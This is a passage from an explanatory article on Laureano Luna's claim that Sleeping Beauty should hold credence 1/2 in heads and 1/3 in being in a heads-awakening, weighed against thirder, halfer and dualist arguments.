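# Laureano Luna's two-credence solution to the Sleeping Beauty problem

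## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the answers Luna inherited

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a probability puzzle in which a person wakes without knowing whether a coin toss has led to one awakening or two, and must decide how strongly to believe that the coin landed heads. Laureano Luna (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty*, answers that the sleeper should have a credence, or degree of belief, of 1/2 that the coin landed heads and 1/3 that the present awakening is one that follows a heads toss, while knowing that these two claims are either both true or both false.

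Most other writers give a single credence. Elga (2000) brought the puzzle into philosophy in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* and argued for 1/3. David Lewis replied in 2001 with an argument for 1/2. About a hundred articles had followed by the time of Winkler's survey *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017).

### The game and its terms

In Luna's version, experimenters toss a fair coin on Sunday evening, and Beauty sleeps in their laboratory through Monday and Tuesday. If the coin lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows these rules from Sunday afternoon. When she wakes, she recognises the laboratory but has no clue to the day or the result of the toss.

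Beauty could be in the Monday heads-awakening, the Monday tails-awakening or the Tuesday tails-awakening. A heads-awakening is one that results from a heads toss. In Luna's version of the game, Beauty also asks the experimenters at each awakening which of the three it is, and they tell her. This makes finding out which awakening she is in a second experiment, alongside the coin toss. The puzzle is what she should believe before they answer.

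A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Everyone agrees that on Sunday, Beauty's credence in Heads, the proposition that the Sunday toss lands heads, is 1/2. A *sample space* is the set of possible outcomes to which one assigns probabilities. The sample space for the toss has two members, heads and tails, while the one for Beauty's question to the experimenters has three, the three awakenings.

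The *conditional probability* of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that A and B both hold, divided by the probability of B. For instance, the probability that Beauty's awakening falls on Monday given heads is 1, because she is not woken on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, a person who learns B should set their new credence in A to their old conditional credence in A given B.

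Beauty may not know what the world is like, and she may not know where she is in it. Philosophers represent the second kind of ignorance with *centred worlds*, each of which is a possible world together with a person and a time in it. If the coin lands tails, there is one possible course of events, but Beauty could be awake on Monday or on Tuesday, which makes two centred worlds. "Today is Monday" is a self-locating proposition, true in one of these centred worlds and false in the other. "The coin landed heads" is uncentred because its truth does not depend on who is thinking about it or when.

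### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga labels the three cases H1 (heads and Monday), T1 (tails and Monday) and T2 (tails and Tuesday), and reasons about Beauty's credences when she first wakes.

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin landed tails. T1 and T2 feel exactly alike from the inside, and the same uncentred propositions are true in both, so she should give them equal credence. Hence P(T1) = P(T2).
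2. Suppose instead that she learned it is Monday. The experimenters could just as well toss the coin after the Monday awakening, since they wake her on Monday whatever it shows. Beauty would then be thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. Hence P(H1) = P(T1).
3. The three cases exclude one another and cover every possibility, so their credences add up to 1. Each must be 1/3.
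4. Beauty is certain that she is in H1 if and only if the coin landed heads. Her credence in Heads is therefore the same as her credence in H1, namely 1/3.

Step 4 looks like bookkeeping, and Elga passes over it quickly. It is the step that Luna will refuse to take.

Elga admits that the result is strange. Between Sunday and Monday, Beauty's credence in Heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although she has learned nothing that rules out a possible world and the drug has not yet affected her memory. Elga's explanation is that on waking she starts to treat the day as relevant to the toss. Her credence in Heads should be 1/2 if today is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Her credence that it is Monday is 2/3, so the weighted average is 1/2 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 1/3.

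The drop conflicts with philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Under that principle, someone who is certain of having a given credence tomorrow, with no new information and no mental mishap in between, should have that credence today. Elga considers Beauty's case a counterexample. Elga also sketches a shorter argument for 1/3, based on the share of awakenings that would follow heads if the experimenters repeated the game many times. Luna's own case for 1/3 starts from that argument.

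### Two ways of holding on to 1/2

David Lewis accepted Elga's first step and rejected the second. He held that only new relevant evidence can change a credence. Beauty knew on Sunday that the experimenters would wake her however the coin landed, so waking gives her no new evidence about the toss and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) expresses this with Bayes' theorem. The probability that Beauty wakes is 1 given Heads and 1 overall, so P(Heads | waking) = (1 × 1/2) ÷ 1 = 1/2.

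A credence of 1/2 in heads leads to trouble when Beauty learns what day it is. She divides the other 1/2 equally between the two tails-awakenings, so her credence in Monday is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the experimenters then tell her it is Monday, conditionalization raises her credence in heads to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. Lewis also agreed with Elga that tossing the coin after the Monday awakening would make no difference, so Beauty could be 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. Winkler finds this position hard to maintain. Those who maintain it are called Lewisian halfers.

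Double halfers hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. Meacham (2008) defended such a view, arguing partly that it respects the continuity of a person's beliefs over time better than Elga's or Lewis's account does. The difficulty is that heads implies Monday, so P(Heads and Monday) equals P(Heads), or 1/2. Dividing that by P(Monday) gives P(Heads | Monday), which is 1/2 only if Beauty is certain on waking that it is Monday. Winkler cites one author, Patrick Hawley, who does not accept that she should be unsure of the day. Other double halfers have to change the updating rule.

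One such change is the Halfer Rule, under which Beauty should update her uncentred beliefs only on the uncentred part of her evidence. Conitzer (2015) states the rule in order to attack it in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*. Beauty knew all along that she would be awake at some point on Monday, so "today is Monday" adds nothing uncentred, and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, proposed a "hybrid" model that also appears to violate conditionalization. Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, suspects that the evidence so far would persuade few probabilists to give up the standard definition of conditional probability. Barlow examines the most mathematically developed substitute and finds that it violates the law of total probability, which Elga's weighted average relies on. The substitute's results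 also depend on how one writes down the sample space.

### Where opinion stands

The question is still open, though opinion leans towards 1/3. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 119 of those who answered the Sleeping Beauty question (27.7%) accepted or leaned towards 1/3 and 80 (18.6%) towards 1/2. The remaining 229 (53.4%) are listed under "other", which does not separate rival solutions from other responses. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) says that thirders are in the majority among published positions. Barlow reports Winkler's suggestion that the literature may understate their lead, because people who think a question is settled are less likely to write papers about it.

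New arguments continue to appear on both sides. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* defends 1/2. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends 1/3 using the example of an outsider, Prince Probability. He knows that the experimenters will wake Beauty at least once, so his credence in Heads is 1/2. He moves to 1/3 only when he enters a laboratory and meets her awake. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes that some observers think the problem has no determinate answer.

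Ackermans tries to refute the Lewisian halfers from premises they already accept. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, before the time at which the experimenters might wake her. The dream gives her no evidence about the coin, so her credence in Heads is 1/2, and part of that 1/2 is her credence that the coin landed heads and today is Tuesday. Waking rules out this possibility but neither of the tails cases, so by conditionalization her credence in Heads must fall below 1/2. If she also regards the two days as equally likely while dreaming, and as independent of the toss, each of the four combinations of day and coin result starts at 1/4, and ruling out one leaves her with a credence of 1/3 in Heads. Ackermans considers and rejects a possible Lewisian reply that a Beauty who reasons in her dreams is not the Beauty of the original problem. The argument is less of a threat to double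 halfers, since some of them already reject the updating rule it depends on.

### Groisman and Peter Lewis

A smaller group of writers, whom Winkler calls dualists, think that either number can be correct, depending on how the question is interpreted. Luna's proposal builds on this view.

Groisman (2008), in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, argued that the words "the coin landed heads" do not define an event until one specifies an experimental setup. In the setup of coin tossing, they refer to the toss, and the probability is 1/2. In the setup of wakening, they mean "this awakening is a heads-awakening", and the probability is 1/3. Because the experimenters ask Beauty when she wakes, Groisman takes the question in the wakening sense and agrees with the thirders that her answer should be 1/3. Her beliefs on Sunday and on waking are about different events, so she has not changed her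 mind.

To remove the psychology from the puzzle, Groisman replaces Beauty with a machine. It tosses a fair coin and puts one green ball in a box if the coin lands heads, or two red balls if it lands tails. After a large number N of tosses the box holds about N/2 green balls and N red ones, 3N/2 in all. The probability that a given toss puts a green ball in the box is 1/2, yet a ball picked at random from the full box is green with probability 1/3. People find this paradoxical, Groisman thinks, only when they confuse putting a green ball in with taking one out. (Groisman also gives 1/3 as the average number of green balls per toss, which is a slip: the average number is 1/2, and 1/3 is the green share of all the balls.)

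The arithmetic is sound, and the distinction still has supporters. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) restates it to deflate the problem. It is less clear how well the machine models Beauty's situation. After a single toss, the box contains one green ball or two red ones, so a random pick is green half the time. The figure of 1/3 appears only when the machine pools the balls from many tosses, but Beauty's game has one toss, and nobody draws her awakening from a pool. Groisman can reply that probability is long-run relative frequency, as the article defines it, but a halfer need not accept that awakenings are the right thing to count. The forum post *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*, which credits Groisman with the idea that both answers are valid, also questions whether the machine and the game have the same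 structure.

In *Credence and self-location*, a 2009 preprint published in *Synthese* in 2010, Peter Lewis reached the same two numbers through the theory of belief. He held that Beauty's credence should be 1/2 in the uncentred proposition that the coin came up heads, and 1/3 in the centred proposition that it came up heads and today is Monday. When Beauty is awake, these propositions are materially equivalent (both true or both false), but he thought a rational person may still give them different credences.

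The usual objection assumes that an uncentred proposition is just a special kind of centred one, which Peter Lewis thinks the whole debate has left unquestioned. Heads is then the set of centred worlds in which the coin lands heads. Once Beauty knows that she is in a laboratory awakening, the only such case left is the Monday heads-awakening, so there are no longer two distinct propositions that could have different credences. Peter Lewis argues that without this assumption Beauty can keep conditionalization, Reflection, and the Principal Principle, by which credences should match known objective chances. Thirders have to modify or drop the first two, and halfers the third.

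Under the rules of the game, the coin landed heads if and only if Beauty, on waking, is in a heads-awakening. Luna follows Peter Lewis in addressing this equivalence directly, and faults Groisman for not doing so. Most people are inclined to accept a principle that Luna labels (PE): a rational agent who knows that one proposition holds exactly when another does gives both the same credence. Elga's fourth step depends on it, and Winkler doubts that most mathematicians would allow equivalent events to have different probabilities. Luna suspects that the appeal of (PE) is why Groisman's article did not end the debate. Groisman does mention a "one-to-one" correspondence between the two questions put to Beauty, but adds only that they are still different, and in a later article with two colleagues reasons in accordance with (PE).

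Groisman does not explain how one of Beauty's two events can have probability 1/2 and the other 1/3 when the two always occur together. The ball machine cannot explain this, because its two events do not imply each other. A given toss may put a green ball in the box and the final pick may still bring out a red one, so it is unsurprising that their probabilities differ.

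## Two events and two credences: the coin landing heads and being in a heads-awakening

Luna's proposal concerns a single moment, after Beauty wakes and before the experimenters tell her which awakening she is in. At that moment she should have two credences:

- P(Heads) = 1/2, as on Sunday.
- P(H-awakening) = 1/3. H-awakening is the proposition that her present awakening is a heads-awakening.

So Beauty should be 1/2 confident that the coin landed tails and 2/3 confident that she is in a tails-awakening. Groisman had reached the same two numbers, one for each sense of "the coin landed heads". In Luna's account, Beauty uses the first credence to work out the second, since heads-awakenings make up a third of all awakenings in the long run only because heads and tails are equally likely.

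Luna argues for both figures from long-run frequencies, and adds that waking gives Beauty no reason to revise her opinion of the toss.

### Beauty's question as a random experiment

Nobody draws Beauty's awakening at random, so it is not obvious that the answers to "Which awakening is this?" have probabilities in the way that the outcomes of a coin toss do. Luna therefore has Beauty ask the experimenters this question each time she wakes. She cannot predict the answer, so for her, asking is like a random experiment with three possible outcomes.

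Luna also takes the experiment to be unbiased, because Beauty asks at every awakening and so includes each one exactly once. If she asked only on Mondays, about half the answers over many games would be "the heads-awakening", and if she asked only on Tuesdays, none would be. Luna concludes that Beauty's probability of being in a particular awakening equals the game's tendency to produce that awakening rather than the others, and that this tendency should show up as a relative frequency over many repeated games.

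### From frequencies to probabilities

Luna links frequency to probability through Theorem 1, a corollary of the strong law of large numbers. The theorem equates an outcome's probability with the number that its relative frequency approaches, with probability 1, as the number of repetitions of the experiment goes to infinity.

We can prove this by scoring each heads as 1 and each tails as 0. The average score over n tosses is then the share of tosses that landed heads, and the expected score of one toss is 1 × P(heads) + 0 × P(tails) = P(heads). By the strong law of large numbers, the average score converges to the expected score with probability 1, so the share of heads converges to P(heads).

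Suppose that the experimenters play the game n times and the coin lands heads in Z of them. For a fair coin, Z/n tends to 1/2. Beauty wakes once for each heads and twice for each tails, so there are Z + 2(n − Z) = 2n − Z awakenings, or about 3n/2. The share of heads-awakenings is Z/(2n − Z), which tends to (1/2) ÷ (3/2) = 1/3. In a thousand games, Beauty can expect about 500 heads-awakenings out of 1,500. Luna applies Theorem 1 to both limits and gets a probability of 1/2 for Heads and 1/3 for H-awakening. Beauty can do the same calculation, and her credences should match the probabilities she knows.

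Thirders often use the second limit to support a credence of 1/3 in Heads. Luna traces this to an ambiguity in the word "time", which can mean an awakening or a toss. A Beauty who always answers "heads" when asked how the coin landed will be right at a third of her awakenings, but about half of the tosses. When the coin lands tails, she gives the same wrong answer to the same question on Monday and on Tuesday, and Luna thinks this should count as one failure. When she is asked which awakening she is in, the question is different each day because "this awakening" refers to a different awakening, so a Beauty who always answers "the heads-awakening" is right a third of the time.

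Bets on the coin involve the same double counting. Suppose an outside observer offers Beauty a bet at every awakening, in which she pays a if the coin landed heads and receives b if it landed tails. She collects twice on tails, so Barlow calculates that the observer breaks even on average over the week when a = 2b. For a single bet, these odds would be fair to someone with a credence of 1/3 in heads, but here someone with a credence of 1/2 could accept them too. Luna cites Bradley and Leitgeb, who argued in 2006 that betting odds and credences differ in this problem for a similar reason.

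### Are awakenings random draws?

The strong law, as Luna uses it, requires independent trials with the same probabilities each time. Luna checks this condition for the coin toss but not for the awakenings, which do not satisfy it. The awakenings are not independent, because a Tuesday tails-awakening always follows a Monday tails-awakening. Their probabilities also vary. The first awakening is a heads-awakening with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 3/8, and the probability approaches 1/3 as the series continues.

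The long-run share of heads-awakenings is still 1/3, which follows from the strong law of large numbers applied to the tosses. But that share does not by itself establish the probability that *this* awakening is a heads-awakening. Theorems about dependent sequences would give a probability of 1/3 only for an awakening far along in a long series, and Beauty plays just one game.

A series of posts on the forum LessWrong bases an objection on this dependence. *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*, which is about Groisman's ball machine, attributes the whole dispute to the phrase "this awakening". Thirders treat it as a random draw from three possibilities, and halfers as one from two, one for each result of the toss. A sequel, *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* (2024), uses a simulation to reject the thirders' reading. One list records the day and the coin result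 at every awakening in many games, and another is made by repeatedly drawing from the three possibilities at random. Each possibility makes up about a third of both lists, but the lists can be told apart because every Tuesday tails-awakening in the first comes straight after a Monday one, which is not true of the second.

*Lessons from Failed Attempts to Model Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2024) describes a game in which a random number picks one of the three awakenings and the experimenters then place the coin to match. The right credence in heads is 1/3 in this game, but nobody tosses a coin. In *Sleeping Beauty in Flatland* (2004), Franceschi had already objected that the argument for 1/3 mistakenly treats the problem like a repeated experiment.

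The LessWrong posts do not discuss Luna, but their objection applies to Luna's claim that Beauty's question works as a random trial. It only partly succeeds. Beauty cannot see the list of awakenings or remember the previous entry, so the order of the entries does not help her work out which one she is in. *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* goes further and treats "this awakening is on Monday" as an ill-defined event, which is hard to accept in Luna's version, where Beauty asks about the awakening and the experimenters answer truthfully. The objection does show that Luna cannot derive 1/3 from the strong law alone, and also needs the premise that Beauty should consider herself equally likely to be in any of the awakenings that the game might produce.

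### One game or many

Bostrom accepts that the share of heads-awakenings would tend to 1/3 if the experimenters repeated the game, but holds that Beauty should reason differently about merely possible awakenings than about ones that will actually happen. Luna replies that probability, unlike statistics, deals with possible cases as well as actual ones. On Luna's view, someone who accepts the limit of 1/3 but keeps a different credence must reject either Theorem 1 or the Principal Principle.

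Burock (2022), in *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, calculates how much difference repetition makes. Burock treats a fixed number of games as one experiment and asks what proportion of its awakenings one should expect to be heads-awakenings. With one game, the proportion is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the expected proportion is 1/2. With two games, there are four equally likely results:

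| Tosses | Heads-awakenings | All awakenings | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Tails, heads | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The average of the four proportions is (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) ÷ 4 = 5/12. For three games it is 31/80, and Burock's computations indicate that it approaches 1/3 as the number of games goes to infinity. Burock infers that the frequency argument supports 1/3 only for an endless series, and that for a single game it favours 1/2 or is at best neutral.

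The table also gives Luna's 1/3, since 4 of the 12 awakenings across the four results are heads-awakenings. The same calculation gives 1/3 for any number of games, including one. Burock is right that this is the wrong way to find an expected proportion, because the average of several ratios is not generally the ratio of the averages. But the dispute is over whether Beauty's credence should follow the expected proportion. Burock's average weights each pair of tosses equally, however many awakenings it leads to, whereas Luna's calculation weights each awakening equally because Beauty asks her question at every one.

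Burock also objects that Luna seems to divide the number of heads-awakenings by a constant, even though the total number of awakenings is random. This doesn't affect the limit, because the total divided by n converges to 3/2 with probability 1.

Barlow derives Burock's figures differently. Suppose Beauty takes part for several weeks, with one game a week, and on waking knows neither the week nor the day. A halfer gives each sequence of tosses its ordinary probability and divides it equally among the awakenings in that sequence. With two weeks, each row of the table has probability 1/4, and the halfer's credence that this week's coin landed heads is 5/12. A thirder gives all 12 awakenings the same probability, 1/12, and arrives at 1/3. As the number of weeks grows, the halfer's credence approaches 1/3. Burock's figures are therefore the credences a halfer should have that the current toss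 landed heads in a series of known length.

Barlow then considers a long series of tosses. Halfers and thirders should both be almost certain that about half of the tosses will land heads and that about a third of the awakenings will be heads-awakenings. The thirder's credence in heads is 1/3 only for the current week's toss and 1/2 for every other week's. Since halfers and thirders predict the same two limiting frequencies, those frequencies cannot show which of them is right about a single awakening.

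This undermines one of Luna's closing claims, that 1/2 and 1/3 are "the only assignments consistent with the strong law of large numbers". A Lewisian halfer who gives H-awakening a credence of 1/2 in a single game does not contradict the law. Barlow finds it more reasonable to count awakenings than weeks because the question is what Beauty should believe when she wakes, but he does not consider this argument overwhelming. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, a revision of the same work, concludes that long-run frequencies give no clear answer because the limits are difficult to connect to Beauty's credences in a mathematically precise way.

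Elga's argument also gives a credence of 1/3 in H-awakening, without repeating the game. Luna accepts it as long as "heads" means "this is a heads-awakening" throughout.

### What waking tells Beauty about the toss

Luna's other argument is meant to show that Beauty's 1/3 credence in being in a heads-awakening doesn't carry over to the coin landing heads. When Beauty wakes, the toss that led to her awakening is, for her, just *any* toss in a Sleeping Beauty game. A toss becomes *special* when she learns something about it that is more likely on one result than on the other. Luna holds that Beauty has learned no such thing, so the probability of Heads stays at 1/2.

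To show what a special toss would look like, Luna describes a two-room experiment. Someone tosses a fair coin in room 1. In room 2, you draw a card at random from a box of three, one marked "heads" and two marked "tails". Before you look at your card, someone tells you that it matches the coin. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

The coin has two possible results and the card three, which makes six equally likely combinations. Three of them are matches: heads with the heads card, and tails with either of the tails cards. Only one of the three has the coin landing heads, so the probability of heads given a match is 1/3. The match is evidence about the coin because a match has a probability of 1/3 if the coin lands heads and 2/3 if it lands tails.

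Beauty's situation looks similar. By saying "the awakening I am in now", she picks out one of three possible awakenings, and its type must match the coin. Luna answers that in her case the match was certain from the start, because the rules of the game allow a heads toss to lead only to a heads-awakening and a tails toss only to tails-awakenings. The match has a probability of 1 whichever way the coin landed, so learning of it cannot change the probability of Heads.

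This is effective against thirders who say that waking gives Beauty information about the toss. It is less effective against Elga, who agrees that it doesn't but thinks her credence should change anyway, because she no longer knows what day it is.

This argument is also in some tension with the one from frequencies. In a thousand games, about 1,000 of the 1,500 awakenings follow a tails toss. If Beauty may regard her awakening as typical of the 1,500, a thirder will ask why she should not regard the toss that caused it as a typical cause of an awakening, which is tails two times out of three. Calling it "any toss" counts each toss once, however many awakenings it produced. Luna weights by awakenings for one proposition and by tosses for the other, and justifies this by assigning the two propositions to separate sample spaces.

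### The dreaming Beauty

Ackermans's lucid-dream argument directly challenges the idea that waking gives Beauty no relevant information. The first version, *Why Everyone Should Be a Thirder* (2024), derives a credence of 1/3 in heads from six premises. Three together imply that, in the dream, Beauty assigns a credence of 1/4 to each of the four combinations of day and coin result. The others are that her credences obey the probability axioms, that she gives equal credence to propositions logically equivalent given her evidence, and that she updates by conditionalization when waking rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday.

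Some philosophers object to conditionalizing on self-locating propositions because their truth can change over time. Ackermans replies that "today" refers to the whole day, so Beauty considers the same proposition in her dream and after waking. Another objection is that she could never learn the opposite, that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, because she would be asleep. Ackermans answers this in the 2026 version with another case. You do not know which day of June it is, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, you will die in five seconds unless today is 1 June. You could never learn that you had died, but if you survive, your credence in tails should be 30/31.

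Luna's article predates both versions, so any reply has to be inferred from its principles. The June case would not be a problem for Luna's solution. Your survival was not certain beforehand, so it makes the toss special, as the matching card does, whereas Beauty was always going to wake at least once.

The 2026 version acknowledges that the argument does not work in the game as Luna describes it, where Beauty receives the drug only if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, she remembers Monday when she dreams on Tuesday, so a dreaming Beauty with no such memory can already rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday. But Luna's reasoning does not depend on when Beauty receives the drug, and a solution that failed when the experimenters gave it to her every Monday would be of little interest.

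Luna would do better to accept the calculation but deny that it concerns the toss. Luna holds that when Beauty combines "heads" with a day of the week, "heads" describes her own place in the game rather than the toss. The two readings have the same probability in the dream, because she dreams on two mornings whichever way the coin lands, so half of all dreams belong to heads games, just as half of all tosses are heads. Waking rules out one of the four combinations of toss and day and reduces her credence that she is in a heads game *today* from 1/2 to 1/3, which is Luna's figure for H-awakening.

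Ackermans needs the premise about equivalent propositions, which is in effect (PE), to conclude that Beauty's credence in Heads is also 1/3. The 2026 version relies on it too, by treating "the coin lands heads" as interchangeable with "heads and Monday, or heads and Tuesday". Luna's principles would rule out that step. In the 2024 version, Ackermans does not defend the premise, on the grounds that nobody in the Sleeping Beauty literature had challenged it. However, Luna had done so four years earlier, and Peter Lewis a decade before that.

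## Whether propositions known to imply each other can differ in probability

Beauty knows that Heads and H-awakening are either both true or both false. The principle (PE) requires equal credence in propositions known to be equivalent, so her credence can be 1/2 in Heads and 1/3 in H-awakening only if (PE) is false.

### The ordinary proof and its scope

The usual argument for (PE) is that if p implies q, then p holds in exactly the cases where p and q both hold, so P(p) = P(p and q). If q also implies p, then P(q) = P(p and q) as well, so P(p) = P(q).

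Luna accepts as a theorem that propositions known to imply each other have the same probability, and illustrates it with the roll of a die. "Even and greater than 3" and "either 4 or 6" describe the same set of outcomes, and a single set of outcomes can have only one probability, in this case 1/3.

Luna objects that the proof does not always apply, because it uses P(p and q), the probability of one event in one sample space. People defend (PE) by saying that q is true whenever p is, and vice versa. Luna takes "whenever p" to mean "in all the possible outcomes that make p true". If p is about one experiment and q about another, this makes sense only in a combined space, where each outcome specifies a result for both experiments. The two-room experiment with the coin and the cards has such a space. Luna thinks that Beauty's game does not, and that "whenever" therefore has no clear meaning there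 and the proof does not apply.

Luna's reason is that the two spaces contain different kinds of thing. Heads belongs to a space of two possible futures after the Sunday toss, while H-awakening belongs to a space of three possible locations for Beauty. The toss determines which future occurs, whereas the answer to Beauty's question to the experimenters only tells her where she is in a history that the toss has already settled. Luna therefore holds that only her 1/2 is the probability of a future, and denies that she gives one future two different probabilities.

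*Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty* criticises Groisman for treating the toss and the awakenings as disconnected, when in Beauty's game the toss determines the awakenings. Luna accepts this connection but holds that it guarantees only that the two propositions are either both true or both false.

### What Theorem 3 proves

Luna also gives a formal version of the argument. In plain words, with "world" meaning a member of a sample space, it has four parts:

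1. A world supports a proposition if the proposition is true should that world become actual (Definition 2).
2. When the worlds in a space are equally likely, a proposition's probability is the share of them that support it (Laplace's rule).
3. Two worlds from different spaces are linked if one becomes actual exactly when the other does (Definition 3).
4. Propositions p and q are equivalent across two spaces if, for every linked pair, the world in p's space supports p exactly when the world in q's space supports q (Theorem 2).

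Heads and H-awakening are equivalent because the heads world, which supports Heads, is linked to the Monday heads-awakening, which supports H-awakening. But one of the two worlds supports Heads, while one of the three awakenings supports H-awakening. By Theorem 3, the two propositions therefore have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3 despite being equivalent.

Luna's Definition 2 goes wrong if its arrow is read as the material conditional, as is usual in elementary logic. A material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so any world that does not become actual would support every proposition. Suppose the coin landed tails and today is Monday. Both coin worlds then support Tails, which gets a probability of 1, while Heads still gets 1/2. H-awakening gets 2/3, because the two awakenings other than Beauty's current one support it trivially. Definition 3 goes wrong similarly, because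 it then links any two worlds that do not become actual.

Luna must mean something stronger, and describes the linked worlds as "compelled by their experimental setups" to become actual together or not at all. So a world should count as supporting p only if the rules of the game guarantee that p is true when that world becomes actual. This reading restores the intended figures and leaves the heads world and the Monday heads-awakening as the only linked pair.

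Theorem 2 is still too permissive. It counts Tails and "this is the Monday tails-awakening" as equivalent, because neither world in the one linked pair supports its proposition. On Tuesday, however, Tails is true and the second proposition is false. The obvious repair is to check every combination of toss and awakening that the rules allow: heads with the Monday heads-awakening, and tails with either tails-awakening. Heads and H-awakening agree in all three combinations. But a list of the allowed combinations is a combined sample space. If Beauty's game lacks anything, it is a way to assign probabilities to the members of that space.

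### Two answers for heads given Monday

To show that nobody can assign them consistently, Luna begins with four values:

- P(Heads) = 1/2.
- P(Monday) = 2/3, because two of the three equally likely awakenings fall on Monday.
- P(Monday | Heads) = 1.
- P(Monday | Tails) = 1/2.

Monday is twice as likely given heads as given tails. Since heads and tails start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem makes heads twice as likely as tails given Monday, so P(Heads | Monday) = 2/3. But heads also raises the probability of Monday from 2/3 to 1, a factor of 3/2, so Monday must raise the probability of heads by the same factor, from 1/2 to 3/4.

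The law of total probability shows the conflict more quickly, since it gives P(Monday) = 1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, not 2/3. Both of Luna's calculations divide P(Heads and Monday), which is 1/2, by the probability of Monday, but one in effect uses 3/4 for that probability and the other uses 2/3.

The same problem appears if we try to fill in a table of the combined outcomes:

| | Monday heads-awakening | Monday tails-awakening | Tuesday tails-awakening | Total |
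|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | ? | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tails | 0 | ? | ? | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The top left cell would have to be 1/2 to complete its row and 1/3 to complete its column. The two-room experiment has the same totals before anyone mentions a match, but they are consistent there because a heads toss can occur with a tails card.

Lewisian halfers resolve the conflict by keeping P(Heads) = 1/2 and raising P(Monday) to 3/4. Thirders keep P(Monday) = 2/3 and lower P(Heads) to 1/3, after which both of Luna's calculations give 1/2 for heads given Monday. Keeping 1/2 and 2/3 and lowering P(Monday | Tails) to 1/3 would also be consistent. But Beauty would then have no evidence for considering Tuesday twice as likely as Monday if the coin landed tails, and her credence in H-awakening would be 1/2. Luna instead keeps P(Heads) = 1/2 and P(Monday) = 2/3 and gives up the joint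 space. The drawback is that "the probability of heads given Monday" no longer has a meaning if "heads" refers to the toss.

### Barlow's joint space

Barlow constructs a joint space for Beauty's game that obeys Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard rules of probability. Each member pairs a coin result with a day. An outside observer is uncertain only about the coin, while Beauty is uncertain about both the coin and the day, and Barlow finds it natural to treat her two kinds of ignorance alike. He does not require her waking probabilities to match the coin's objective chance. The space can therefore carry different probability measures, including these two:

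| Outcome | Halfer measure | Thirder measure |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads, Tuesday | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Barlow uses two principles to choose between the halfer and thirder measures. His Principle of Indifference extends the first step of Elga's argument, that the two days are equally likely given tails. Both measures satisfy this principle. To illustrate his Principle of Equivalent Information, he imagines that the outside observer telephones Beauty on Monday and they tell each other everything they know about the experiment. They then have the same information, so they should agree that the probability of heads is 1/2. The halfer measure makes it 2/3 for Beauty, so only the thirder measure satisfies both principles.

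Luna has therefore shown only that no joint space contains both 1/2 and 1/3, not that no joint space exists. Luna's claim is that there is no way to fill in the table "consistent with theorem 1", the frequency theorem from which Luna gets both values. A defender of (PE) can agree and conclude that one of the values is not Beauty's credence. To explain the failure of (PE) by the lack of a joint space, Luna would first have to establish both credences, and anyone who accepts both has already given up (PE).

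The difference between futures and locations does not provide an independent reason either. Someone who has lost track of the day of the week and has not seen how a fair coin landed can sensibly give a probability of 1/14 to "the coin landed heads and today is Monday". Luna allows for such cases by claiming only that the two kinds of space cannot *always* combine. In Beauty's game, they cannot combine because of the pair of numbers.

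Luna could reply that Barlow's thirder measure is correct but that "heads" in it means H-awakening, because it is combined with a day. However, the event Barlow calls heads is true or false regardless of which day it is, which normally makes a proposition uncentred.

The reply also makes it hard to say what credence Beauty has in the statement "the coin landed heads, but this is not a heads-awakening". She knows it is false. If her credence in it is therefore 0, her credence in Heads equals her credence that Heads and H-awakening are both true. The same reasoning applies to H-awakening, so her credences in Heads and H-awakening must be equal. Luna's own argument about waking assigns probability 1 to the coin and the awakening matching, which implies probability 0 for a mismatch. To avoid the conclusion, Luna would have to treat that 1 as a loose way of saying that the rules guarantee a match.

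The blog post *Wilhelm and Lando on centred credence and chance* makes a similar objection to another proposal that assigns 1/2 to an uncentred heads proposition and 1/3 to a centred one. The post considers a game with a coin toss on each of the two days. If the Monday coin lands heads, Beauty is awake only on Monday, so "today's coin lands heads" is also true. She therefore cannot be more confident that the Monday coin lands heads than that today's coin does without violating the probability calculus. Luna's two propositions are different, but his solution raises the same question of which laws of probability still hold between centred and uncentred propositions.

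The two sides disagree about what a sample space represents. Luna follows Groisman in defining events relative to an experimental setup, so two experiments can have separate sample spaces. But (PE) is about the credences of one person at one time, and Beauty is considering both propositions when she wakes.

### Two tickets at every awakening

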